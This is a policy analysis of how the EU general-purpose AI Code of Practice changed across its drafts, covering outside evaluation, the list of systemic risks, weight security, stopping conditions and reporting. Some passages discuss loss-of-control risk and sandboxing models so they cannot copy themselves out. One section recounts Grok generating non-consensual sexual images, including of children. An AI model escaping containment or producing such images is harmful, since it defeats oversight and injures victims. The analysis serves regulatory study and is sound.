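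The market for outside assessment is young, which can be an argument for or against requiring it. Opponents of the duty pointed out that few experts could assess systemic risks and that the standards for judging their work were still developing. Soder and Oueslati argued that a firm duty would give new evaluation organisations the certainty they needed to enter the market. They wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only after a four-week search had failed. The 20 business days in the final text equal four weeks, but the match doesn't prove that their paper caused the change. The chairs kept the "similarly safe" exemption, which Soder and Oueslati's proposal would have ruled out.

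Soder and Oueslati also compared internal testing to companies setting and marking their own exams, and cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as warnings. This conflict of interest is their best argument, because evaluators of AI models have wide discretion over methods, and a provider could use it to get a favourable result.

The claim that outside tests would help small businesses that build on large models was less persuasive. The tests under Appendix 3.5 concern dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control. A start-up that uses a model to sort invoices would learn little from them about whether the model sorts invoices correctly, and the results go to the AI Office, not to customers.

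After the third draft appeared, the law firm Slaughter and May reported that some technology industry bodies were still criticising the external assessments as "burdensome" despite the compromise.

### The legal objection and recital 114

Opponents also argued that lawmakers had already decided against compulsory outside assessment, so the chairs could not bring it back through a code. Article 55 of the AI Act gives this argument some support, since it requires providers to evaluate their models but does not specify that outsiders must do it. Recital 114 mentions testing "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Opponents took this to mean that each provider could choose, while the chairs thought it allowed a code to set out when external testing was appropriate.

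The chairs' reading is at least as natural, because "as appropriate" sets a standard that a provider can fail to meet, rather than leaving the choice to the provider. But the recital mentions internal and external testing side by side, so it gives little support for requiring an outside test of every model. Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft came close to requiring this and was open to the objection.

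The final text is much less open to this objection, because it requires an outside test only when a model is not similarly safe and an evaluator is available. Legislators can leave a universal duty out of a law without forbidding a conditional one in a voluntary code. A provider that objects can refuse to sign and try to show that its internal tests were adequate. The objection still matters somewhat in practice, because signing is the more predictable way to show compliance and a provider that does not sign may have to defend doing less than the code requires.

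### Access and a safe harbour after release

Some problems show up only after many people have used a model, so the chairs wrote a separate duty for testing after release. Under the first draft, signatories would "enable meaningful independent testing", which could include access for researchers and assurances against retaliation. Few respondents objected, according to the chairs' note in the second draft.

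Measure 16.2 of the second draft turned those assurances into a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who follow agreed rules. Without one, a provider could sue researchers for breaking its terms of use or close their accounts. The measure also had six KPIs, which fared very differently.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for access | Published protocols (KPI 16.2.1) | Published selection criteria | Published selection criteria |
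| Bug bounties, or rewards for finding flaws | A programme with rewards (KPI 16.2.2) | One method to consider | One method to take into account |
| Wait for access | 30 days after a formal request (KPI 16.2.3) | No limit | No limit |
| Wait before publishing | 60 days (KPI 16.2.4) | At most 30 days | At most 30 business days |
| Findings in the Model Report | All independent results (KPI 16.2.5) | Consolidated results allowed | No separate duty for these findings |
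| Safe harbour | A policy protecting good-faith testers (KPI 16.2.6) | No retaliation, on four conditions | No retaliation, on five conditions |

The final text normally lets researchers publish sooner than the original KPI did. If a researcher reported a flaw on Monday 7 September 2026, they could publish from 6 November under the second draft and from 7 October under the third. Under the final text, the provider can normally delay publication until 19 October, ignoring public holidays. It can ask for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase systemic risk.

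By contrast, the chairs removed the 30-day deadline for access. Signatories must give "an adequate number" of evaluators "adequate free access", but a provider could take months to answer an application and might have replaced the model by then. Stakeholders had objected to another phrase in the second draft, "non-restrictive access", and the chairs responded in the third draft by accepting access through an API, the interface that software developers use. They did not explain why they removed the deadline.

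Samwald and colleagues specified in more detail what evaluators must be able to study: the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any available chains of thought. But they also extended the "similarly safe" exemption to this access, which the third draft had not done. A provider can therefore argue that its model is "similarly safe" both to avoid outside testing before release and to refuse evaluators free access afterwards.

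The safe harbour survived almost intact. Evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, use their findings to make threats or ignore the disclosure procedure. The final text adds that they must not intentionally use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety. The safe harbour covers "the independent external evaluators", which probably means those the provider has accepted under its published criteria, so a researcher who tests a public chatbot without applying may not be protected.

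Providers also gained more freedom to use evaluators' test inputs and outputs. The third draft barred providers from storing and analysing this material without permission. For testing after release, the final text lets them analyse it to reduce systemic risk, but they still need permission to train models on it. The stricter ban remains for testing before release.

### What outsiders can learn about signatories' practice

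The list of companies that have signed the code is public, and *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial web edition by one of the vice-chairs, links to it. It is much harder to establish how those companies have used external evaluators in 2025 and 2026, because the fullest evidence goes to the AI Office.

In its Model Report, a signatory must include any available reports from the evaluators it used before release, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain why it chose those evaluators. It must also describe the access and resources it gave them, or arrange for them to send that information directly to the Office. If it used no evaluators, it must show that an exemption applied.

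The public version can be much less detailed. Measure 10.2 requires a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary must give a high-level account of the results and safeguards, but it need not name the evaluators or mention a failed search for them. If a model is "similarly safe", the provider need not publish a summary.

Companies can disclose more than they have to, and those that have paid for a thorough outside test have a reason to advertise it. Published accounts are therefore likely to overstate how often signatories use external evaluators. To show the real rate, the AI Office would have to count the exemptions in the Model Reports and publish the total.

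## The list of risks in the EU code

Outside evaluators test a model only for the risks its provider has identified, so they don't test for any the provider has overlooked. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, criticised this limit in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The GPAI code partly addresses the problem by listing risks that every signatory must assess. The chairs cut that list from six risks to four, and their removal of large-scale discrimination in March 2025 started a dispute over the meaning of "systemic risk" in the AI Act.

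### From six risks to four

In the table, "mandatory" means that every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
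| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Mandatory, with persuasion | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Example of another risk | Example of another risk |
| Privacy | Example of another risk | Example of another risk | Example of another risk | Example of another risk |
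| Duty on other risks | Signatories "may identify" them | Signatories "are invited to draw from" a list | Signatories must select those that meet two conditions | Signatories must follow a set process to find them |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed automated AI research under its own heading because models could greatly speed up AI development, with unpredictable results. The final text drops the heading and treats autonomous AI development as one possible cause of humans losing control of a model. If a lab's staff used a model to double the pace of their research but kept it firmly under control, the lab would probably have less to assess than under the first draft.

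The chairs also rewrote the manipulation category. In the first draft, it covered disinformation, election interference and loss of trust in the media. In the third, it was about distorting people's decisions, for instance through large-scale fraud, and its description did not mention elections or democracy. Samwald and colleagues brought democratic processes back in the final text.

The drafts narrowed the risk of discrimination before removing it from the list. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* excluded intentional misuse from this risk, so it covered a model that was itself biased but not one that someone used to discriminate on purpose. The third draft mentioned non-discrimination only as an example of a fundamental right that might be at risk. All four texts included bias as a possible source of other systemic risks.

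### What a provider must do about a listed risk

For each of the four risks on the final list, a provider must write scenarios of how harm could occur, evaluate the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It must also define risk tiers, use them to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and reduce the risk if it is not. For any other risk, the provider must do this only if it concludes that the risk is systemic.

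Suppose recruiters use a large model to rank job applications, and the model tends to place applicants with foreign-sounding names lower. The first two drafts required the model's provider to assess large-scale discrimination even if it thought the risk did not meet the legal definition of systemic risk. The third required this only if the provider could reasonably foresee the risk and the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. The final text requires the provider to consider discrimination, but allows it to decide that the risk is not systemic and go no further. The provider must describe in its Model Report how it identified risks, so the AI Office can at least question the decision.

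Measure II.3.1 of the third draft stated that signatories "shall additionally select" other systemic risks that met the conditions, so critics were not quite accurate in calling the draft's second tier "optional" or "voluntary". The second draft was less consistent, because signatories would "commit to considering" additional risks in Section 3.3, but Commitment 7 only invited them to draw on the same list.

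The critics were more accurate about the likely effect, because providers would have judged for themselves whether the conditions applied. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs described the additional risks as ones that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate". CDT thought the conditions would actively discourage companies from looking at fundamental rights.

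### The legal argument for removing discrimination

The chairs gave two short reasons for the change. They had focused the list on risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and they considered some of the other risks serious but better addressed by other laws. The first reason comes from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Set out in full, the argument is:

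1. The safety chapter spells out duties under Article 55, which concern systemic risks.
2. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.
3. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models.
4. Discrimination and privacy violations also arise from much weaker models, and even from ordinary software.
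5. They are therefore not specific to high-impact capabilities, and the code should not require every signatory to treat them as systemic.

Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights among the harms that can give a risk a significant impact on the EU market. As a separate condition, a risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities, so the mention of fundamental rights does not defeat the argument.

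The argument depends on the meaning of "specific to". Most discrimination falls outside the definition if a risk qualifies only when weaker models do not create it, but some falls inside if advanced capabilities need only make the risk materially worse. The legal analysis *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* also finds two interpretations of the definition, each with its own difficulties over where a risk comes from and how far it affects the EU market.

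The strict meaning is hard to reconcile with the list that the chairs kept. By that meaning, manipulation might not qualify either, because weaker models can already write propaganda in bulk. The chairs had also included discrimination among the five risks in the second draft, in December 2024. The first consideration they gave for choosing those five was the same condition, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. They did not explain why discrimination no longer qualified three months later.

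In a box in the second draft, the AI Office raised a different legal concern, that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that never sign the code. It suggested that the list might ultimately belong in the Office's own guidelines, which would have kept a voluntary code from settling the scope of a binding law. Under Article 56, however, codes should help identify the type and nature of systemic risks, and the list stayed in the code.

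### The reply from Recital 110

CDT answered that the chairs had read the definition too narrowly. It relied mainly on Recital 110 of the AI Act, which mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy in describing the risks of general-purpose models. CDT also argued that, under the Act, systemic risk grows with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. A moderately biased model may do far more damage in thousands of products than in one company's software.

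The recital is good evidence of what legislators had in mind. It does not settle the question, because a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. CDT also acknowledged that the recital refers to risks identified by international approaches, which is weaker than stating that each of those risks always meets the Act's definition.

CDT answered the claim about weaker models more directly, citing research on prejudice against African-American English. Larger models understood the dialect better but could also be more prejudiced against its speakers. If bias can worsen as models improve, some discrimination meets the condition even on a fairly narrow reading. The finding concerns one dialect in the United States, so it gives better support for assessing discrimination in advanced models than for calling the risk systemic in Europe.

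The organisation also pointed to an inconsistency. Breaches of fundamental-rights law count as serious incidents, so a provider could have to report large-scale discrimination after it happened without having been required to look for it beforehand.

Some of the politicians who negotiated the Act agreed with the critics. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they told the Commission's executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen that making it voluntary to address these risks "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between the EU institutions. Their memory of the talks deserves some weight, but courts start from the text that legislators adopted, which includes the words "specific to".

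The chairs' other reason, that different laws deal better with these risks, is easier to test. They named four, and CDT found gaps in each:

- **The AI Act's rules on AI systems** apply to finished products and not to the models inside them. A product built on a powerful model may fall outside the Act's risk categories, and only public bodies and some private ones must assess its impact on fundamental rights.
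- **The General Data Protection Regulation** covers personal data, but whether it applies to a particular model depends on a case-by-case assessment.
- **The Digital Services Act (DSA)** requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act** applies to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

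In the recruitment example, the company that builds the ranking tool may have legal duties, but it cannot easily retrain the model. Under the third draft, it would not have been entitled to know what the provider had done to detect bias. CDT was therefore right that other laws left much of the problem unsolved. But gaps in other laws don't broaden the definition in Article 3(65). If that definition excludes discrimination, legislators would have to change the law.

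CDT overstated one of its points when it claimed that the third draft had omitted environmental risks altogether. Appendix 1.2 listed them among its examples of risks to society.

### The objection that the list was still too long

Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models, had the opposite complaint. In *EU AI Act* (2025), its comments on the third draft, it criticised the decision to "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". It did not say which two, and went on to object to three of the four categories. It argued that only cyber offence could already be measured and reduced using specific, plausible scenarios.

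It cited a study that found no immediate biological risk from current language models. On manipulation, it said there was no convincing evidence that better models played a major part in online misinformation, and it objected that developers would decide for themselves what counted as "harmful". It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that, without agreed methods, large companies could produce results that looked relevant, while small and open developers had no way to prove they had been careful enough.

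Hugging Face proposed moving the disputed risks to the third draft's second tier, at least until the code's first review two years later. This would have left cyber offence as the only mandatory risk.

Hugging Face's point about measurement was reasonable, because an obligation to assess a risk does little good if nobody can tell a good assessment from a bad one, and the burden falls hardest on developers with few staff. But Hugging Face was judging the models of early 2025, while the chairs were also writing for later ones, and models have since become far more capable. If developers don't have to assess a risk until it is well documented, a serious case may occur before anyone has assessed it.

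Although their conclusions differed, Hugging Face and CDT both wanted evidence of harm to count for more. In its comments on the first draft, CDT (2024) complained that the list favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over current harms to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, in an earlier post also titled *EU AI Act*, feared that the chosen categories would draw resources away from risks with more recent evidence. The chairs gave more weight to whether a risk came from the most advanced capabilities, which favours dangers that are severe but not yet common.

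### Two tiers in the final text

The final version of the code distinguishes between systemic risks. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (2025), a brief by Torchio and Goodger for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, incorrectly says that it "does not distinguish between systemic risks" and welcomes the end of the earlier hierarchy.

Appendix 1.4 contains four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyber offence, and harmful manipulation. Under Measure 2.1, a provider must identify all four without asking whether they meet the legal definition. For anything else, it must go through three steps:

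1. **Compile a list of possible systemic risks.** The provider starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy and public mental health, and take account of incidents and relevant information from the AI Office.
2. **Analyse each risk.** Three characteristics are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. Other characteristics, such as speed and irreversibility, merely contribute.
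3. **Decide which of them are systemic.** Those risks then need a full assessment.

Even after a provider identifies another risk as systemic, the code treats it differently from the four specified risks. Measure 4.1 lets the provider use other acceptance criteria for that risk where tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four. Torchio and Goodger themselves asked the AI Office to add discrimination to the appendix in a later revision, which would achieve little if the text treated all risks alike. They also reported criticism of the second draft for making discrimination optional, although that draft still made it mandatory.

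The duty to look for other risks became stronger in the final text. The third draft offered its examples "for potential consideration", but signatories must use the examples in the final text. Samwald and colleagues also added serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights to the capabilities that providers should look for, and made a model's reach one of the contributing characteristics. CDT had wanted reach to count, but under the final text a risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities, whatever the model's reach.

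### A hard case: AI-generated sexual images

Sexual images of children, and of adults who have not consented, cause serious harm, but they do not fit neatly into the definition of systemic risk because people can also make them with older and smaller image generators. The chairs therefore asked commenters on the first draft how the list should deal with such images.

| Text | Status of these images | What the provider had to do |
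|---|---|---|
| First draft | An open question | Nothing specific, though it could add the risk itself |
| Second draft | An additional risk for consideration | Consider it; if systemic, assess it and define tiers |
| Third draft | An example of a risk to fundamental rights | Assess it if foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities; tiers optional |
| Final text | An example of illegal or harmful content | Put it through the three steps; if systemic, assess it fully, with tiers unless they are unsuitable |

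In a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), CDT and other organisations protested that the third draft had downgraded these images to voluntary measures. The images had never been on the mandatory list, so "downgrade" better describes what happened to discrimination.

A real case followed within months of the final text. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photos or show them in sexual positions. The victims included children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users could make sexualized images from ordinary photos that people had posted online.

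xAI, the company behind Grok, had signed the safety and security chapter in 2025. If the model that produced the images counted as one with systemic risk, xAI had to consider this danger before release. It could have argued that the danger was not systemic, because simpler tools could produce similar pictures. The AI Office could have replied that a model which edits any photo on a plain request makes abuse much easier. The final text supports either position, so even a conscientious provider might have stopped at the third step.

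The Commission opened an investigation under the DSA, which Vergnolle treats as a test of that law. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models had not yet taken effect at the time of the scandal. The case partly supports the chairs' view that other laws can deal with such harms, but only because Grok was part of a very large platform. The DSA's risk assessments would not have covered the same model in a small stand-alone app.

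Legislators have since closed much of that gap. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), the AI Act has prohibited AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual sexual content since 2 December 2026. The ban applies whether or not the danger is specific to advanced capabilities. But enforcement depends on national authorities, and The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper enforcement framework.

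## Model security and conditions for stopping in the EU code

A provider can test a model thoroughly and still lose control of it if someone steals its weights, the files that contain the trained model. A thief could run the model on other computers and train away its safeguards. The GPAI code therefore covers protecting weights as well as deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The chairs set a fixed level of security in the second draft but left it out of the final text. The rules on release, by contrast, became stricter during drafting. They initially committed providers only to writing down conditions for stopping, but the final text commits providers to stopping.

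### RAND's security levels

RAND, an American research institute, has published a scale of five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5. It ties each level to the strongest attackers that a company at that level should be able to stop. SL1 is meant to stop amateurs, and SL5 the most determined operations by the most capable states. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes SL3 attackers as "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, and links SL4 to attackers working for states.

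A security level describes a result, so the provider still has to choose controls that achieve it, such as encryption. Someone also has to judge whether those controls would stop the attackers in question.

### Where SL3 came from

Under Sub-Measure 12.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would describe their security measures in their Framework and keep them proportionate to the risk. The measures "could entail" protecting model weights in storage and in use, controlling access, testing and reviewing security, and screening for insider threats. The chairs did not set a required level of security, and asked commenters which cybersecurity standards should apply and how these should differ from standards in other fields.

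Five weeks later, in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs chose SL3 and listed 26 controls that providers had to include. They also named standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, which covers information security management internationally, and NIST 800-53, a US government catalogue of security controls. They encouraged providers that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or higher.

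The chairs said they had specified a level because of "feedback about making mitigations more concrete". The demand for detail therefore came at least partly from commenters, although the chairs had invited it by asking about standards in the first draft. This explanation does not show that commenters wanted SL3. The chairs probably chose that level themselves, since they called it one "that we believe to be appropriate" and said they expected feedback on it.

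The chairs responded differently when some respondents asked for more detail on safety mitigations, such as filters and training a model to refuse dangerous requests. They only encouraged providers to consider six options, because few mitigations were known to work, whereas cybersecurity has many established controls. The maturity of the technology seems to have influenced the chairs at least as much as the comments did.

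HackerOne's *The EU’s GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* reports that the company recommended red-teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bug bounties, and that the final text reflects many of its recommendations. HackerOne sells such services, so it has an interest in the result. Its claim to have influenced the text is more plausible for bug bounties and channels for reporting flaws than for security red-teaming, because the chairs added the first two to the security measures in the second draft. Security red-teaming was already in the first draft.

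### A fixed level or fixed controls

In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs kept SL3, with the words "or equivalent", but turned the controls into "illustrative examples", this time in response to complaints that the security measures were too prescriptive. Providers would have had to reach SL3 but could have chosen how.

The chairs also made the rule on state attackers stricter. Providers that could reasonably foresee attackers of that strength would have had to implement measures in line with SL4. It's doubtful that anyone could have complied. Elsewhere in the draft, the chairs wrote that measures meeting SL4 "do not yet exist", although this was in an example risk tier meant only to illustrate a format.

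In the final text, Samwald and colleagues replaced SL3 with a "Security Goal" that each provider defines by naming the attackers it intends to stop (Measure 6.1). They also made the controls binding again. Appendix 4 sets 25 objectives and attaches controls to each. A provider may replace a control only with an alternative that achieves the same objective, and it must justify the replacement in its Model Report.

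| Subject | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | None | SL3 | SL3 or equivalent | The provider sets its own goal |
| State attackers | Not mentioned | SL4 encouraged if expected | SL4 required if reasonably foreseeable | Part of the goal if expected |
| Controls | Examples | Required | Examples | Required, but replaceable by equivalents |
| Named security standards | An open question | Controls must align with standards "such as" ISO/IEC 27001 | Same | None named in the security clauses |
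| Outside security reviews | An example | Frequent, by an accredited body | An example, "as necessary" | Regular, if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Secret algorithms | Covered if needed to train or use the model | Covered | Covered | Not mentioned in the security clauses |

Encryption shows how the new arrangement works. Both the second draft and the final text list storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip. Under the second draft, a provider that kept its keys in a different kind of secure hardware would have broken a requirement, even if its hardware was better. Under the third draft, it would only have needed to show that its security as a whole met SL3. Under the final text, it can keep its hardware if it explains how that hardware prevents unauthorised access to stored weights.

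Some controls became more demanding. The final list includes periodic tests of staff integrity and checks for tampering with training data. It also keeps a requirement, added in the third draft, that treats the model itself as a possible insider threat. Providers must isolate models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) so that the models can't copy themselves out. But the final list has no equivalent of the second draft's requirement to store weights on dedicated devices.

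### The case for and against removing SL3

Unlike the drafts, the final text has no explanatory boxes, so readers have to infer why SL3 disappeared. Microsoft's comments in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* provide little help. The company asked the chairs to merge the security Commitment with others that overlapped, but it did not ask them to change the security level.

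The wording of the AI Act is a more likely explanation. Article 55 requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, and Commitment 6 of the final text repeats this phrase almost exactly. A provider could have objected that the Act does not mention RAND's scale, or that a secret algorithm is neither a model nor physical infrastructure.

There is also a practical argument for letting the goal vary, because SL3 may be excessive for a model that barely counts as having systemic risk and too low for one that foreign intelligence services want to steal. Measure 6.1 requires the goal to take account of the model's current and expected capabilities and to cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders and any other attackers the provider expects. A provider that expects a state to attack must therefore include states in its goal, which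 the second draft only encouraged.

The disadvantage is that Measure 6.1 does not specify how strong these attackers are. One provider might plan for a lone hacker and another for a criminal group with a budget of €10 million, and both could say that they had covered "non-state external threats". Under SL3, the first provider would clearly have fallen short. The AI Office can still argue that this provider's protection is inadequate, but it no longer has an agreed level to cite. The code now cites RAND's report only as an example of guidance that providers may compare their security against in the Model Report.

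Samwald and colleagues also added an exemption for any model whose capabilities are "inferior to" those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little from stealing a model when they could download a better one.

The exemption does not specify which capabilities count, so it is unclear whether it covers a model that is weaker overall but better at biology. It also removes the controls against sabotage, although sabotage has little to do with theft. An employee who poisons a model's training data can harm its users even if a better model is available for free. An exempt provider would still have to meet the Act's cybersecurity duty, but without the code's list of controls.

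### From writing down conditions to stopping

Security does not help if the provider itself releases a model that is too dangerous. Under Measure 14 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, providers would state in their Framework when they would stop developing or deploying a model, and when they would withdraw or delete an existing one. They could also state when they would go ahead after all, for instance after improving safeguards or presenting a cost-benefit analysis.

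Sub-Measure 14.3 added that providers would specify when their decisions would "have input or require authorisation from external actors", including the AI Office. A provider could have read this as a duty to disclose any such arrangement, or as a sign that the chairs expected some decisions to need approval.

In the second draft, the chairs clarified that providers had to disclose whether outsiders had a say in their decisions, but did not have to give them one. The chairs cited feedback as the reason and noted that this matched the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies had made in Seoul in 2024. The final text keeps this position.

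The chairs also dropped deletion and the cost-benefit route from the second draft, but mentioned neither removal in their note on the "two major changes" to this part. A provider that had decided not to proceed would now have to add safeguards and show through new assessments that the risk was acceptable. The chairs still encouraged providers to consider a model's potential benefits in the Model Report.

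Removing the cost-benefit route made the duty considerably stricter. A provider can nearly always claim large benefits for a new model, such as faster medical research, and it would have weighed the benefits of its own product against harm to other people. The counterargument is that a rule based only on risk leaves out the benefits people lose when a useful model is held back.

Measure 4.2 of the final text is the firmest version of the commitment to stop. Providers will "only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or likely to become so soon, the provider must act before proceeding, which can mean postponing the launch, restricting access or recalling a model already on sale. It must then add safeguards and repeat the risk assessment.

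The rule also covers use, so a lab that postpones a launch because it considers a model's risks unacceptable cannot let its own staff keep using the model. Read literally, the ban on further development would stop training that makes a model safer. But the same Measure requires new safeguards, so it presumably allows such training.

The chairs strengthened the measure on staged release and then made it optional. The second draft required providers to describe "whether and how" they would release a model in stages, so a provider could have complied by writing that it would release everything at once. The third draft required providers to make their best efforts to release in stages where necessary. The final text lists staged access as one of eight examples of safety mitigations, although a provider may still need it to make a model's risks acceptable.

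For models that anyone can download, the decision made before release matters most, because a provider can stop distributing the files but can't retrieve copies people have already made. The chairs acknowledged this in the second draft by requiring plans for withdrawing a model only where it was "not openly released".

### Who decides what is acceptable

Providers judge whether a risk is acceptable by their own criteria, which mostly depend on risk tiers. A tier might be defined by a model's ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack without human help. Under the second draft, providers had to set at least one tier for each identified risk that they considered unacceptable, even if it was unacceptable only without safeguards. Where possible, they would define their tiers on "a fixed and comparable scale".

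The chairs removed the common scale from the third draft because it contradicted their decision to let providers define tiers in different ways. As a result, two labs with equally capable models could reach different conclusions about whether the risk was acceptable. The AI Office would have to compare their reasoning as well as their results.

The final text requires tiers to be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, with at least one higher than the model has reached. The provider then explains how it uses the tiers to decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. It doesn't have to label any tier as unacceptable, so a tier can mark the point at which stronger safeguards become necessary without being an absolute limit.

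### How a safety margin changes the result

A safety margin is the allowance a provider makes for being wrong. The second draft required providers to include one when they explained why their safeguards would reduce an unacceptable risk. In the third draft, the chairs wanted the margin to be "sufficiently wide". Under the final text, it must allow for the possibilities that the model will improve after testing, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that attackers will get around its safeguards.

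Suppose a lab tests how many of 100 simulated computer intrusions its model can complete, and sets its limit at 60. The model completes 52. The lab estimates that a skilled attacker could get the same model to complete six more, and that planned new tools would add another five. The lab should plan for a score of 63, which is over the limit.

If the lab had assumed two and three instead, the adjusted score would have been 57 and the model would have passed. The final text requires an appropriate margin but sets no minimum. The lab must detail the margin in its Model Report, so the AI Office can at least check the assumptions.

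### Forecasting the next tier

Forecasts are meant to give providers time to prepare, since some safeguards take months or years to develop. Under the first draft, providers would estimate when they would develop a model that triggered their indicators of systemic risk. The second draft required an estimate for every tier not yet reached, along with intermediate signs that a model was approaching that tier.

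In the third draft, the chairs limited the forecasts to dangerous capabilities after commenters pointed out that outcomes, such as widespread economic damage, are harder to predict. The chairs also suggested that providers could pool their forecasts through industry groups, and the final text allows joint estimates.

The final text narrows the forecasting duty further. For each risk with tiers, a provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. If a provider has five tiers and its models have reached the second, it must make one forecast instead of the three required by the second draft. This saves effort on distant and unreliable predictions but gives less warning of the higher tiers, for which safeguards may take longest to develop.

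In all four texts, providers promise only an estimate, so a wrong forecast does not in itself breach any of them. But the final text requires providers to state their assumptions and uncertainties, and to use best efforts after release to gather information that would improve the estimate.

### An example: crossing a tier shortly before launch

Suppose the same lab had set its unacceptable tier for cyber offence at 60 completed intrusions and expected to reach it in the middle of next year. Twelve days before the lab launches a new model, its engineers connect the model to better tools, and the model completes 63 intrusions. The lab could add filters that block requests for help with attacks, give access only to vetted security companies or postpone the launch.

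| Text | Could the lab still launch? | Main steps |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Yes, if the conditions in its Framework allowed it, possibly because of the model's benefits | Apply its own conditions and record any cost-benefit analysis |
| Second draft | Only after showing that safeguards kept the risk below the unacceptable level | Follow its process for stopping, add safeguards and reassess |
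| Third draft | Only if the risk became acceptable | Add safeguards, repeat the risk analysis and use best efforts to release in stages where necessary |
| Final text | Only if the risk is acceptable after a safety margin | Add safeguards, repeat the full assessment and make sure that at least one tier remains above the model |

The score of 63 would not by itself have ruled out a launch under any of the texts. Filters don't remove the model's ability to carry out intrusions, but they may make it hard enough for attackers to use. Under the final text, the lab must test the filters against people trying to get around them. It may reuse earlier results that still hold, but twelve days is still well short of the usual 20 business days for an evaluation. The lab would probably have to postpone the launch or begin with a small group of vetted customers.

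The lab might instead try to raise its limit from 60 to 70. Measure 1.1 of the final text requires it to confirm its Framework at least two weeks before launch, but Measure 1.3 allows updates and does not expressly rule out a late change. The lab would have to explain the change in a log that the AI Office can read, and justify accepting a risk that it had called unacceptable days earlier. The second draft's common scale could have made this harder, because the lab would have had to depart from a limit that its competitors also used.

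Postponing the launch would not protect the model from theft, since the weights would still be on the lab's servers. A model that can carry out more intrusions is also a more attractive target for theft. The second draft would have required SL3 whatever the score, and the third would have required SL4 if the lab could reasonably foresee an attack by a state. Under the final text, the lab has to reconsider which attackers its Security Goal should cover.

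## Reports, incident deadlines and whistleblowing in the EU code

If a lab's model crosses a risk tier twelve days before launch, the AI Office can object in time only if it knows. It may find out from the Model Report, an incident report or an employee who comes forward. During drafting, the chairs moved the Model Report to a later date and reduced whistleblower protection to an example of good practice, but they gave incident reports fixed deadlines.

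### When the Model Report arrives

Sub-Measure 20.3 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required signatories to send their reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a new model on the market. The chairs did not specify how many days ahead, so a provider could have sent the report and launched the model on the same day. But the duty also covered decisions during development, so the Office might have received several reports on a model before anyone outside the company used it.

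Providers worried that handing over a report in advance might suggest that they needed approval. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the chairs therefore made the report due by the time the model went on the market, and only encouraged providers to send it two weeks earlier. The third draft omitted that encouragement.

Sub-Measure 20.3 did not let the Office delay a launch or require providers to wait for a reply, so the text gave little support to the providers' worry. Still, an official who reads an alarming report before a launch can call the company, and a company that ignores the call may have to explain itself later. The Office lost this informal influence when the chairs changed the date.

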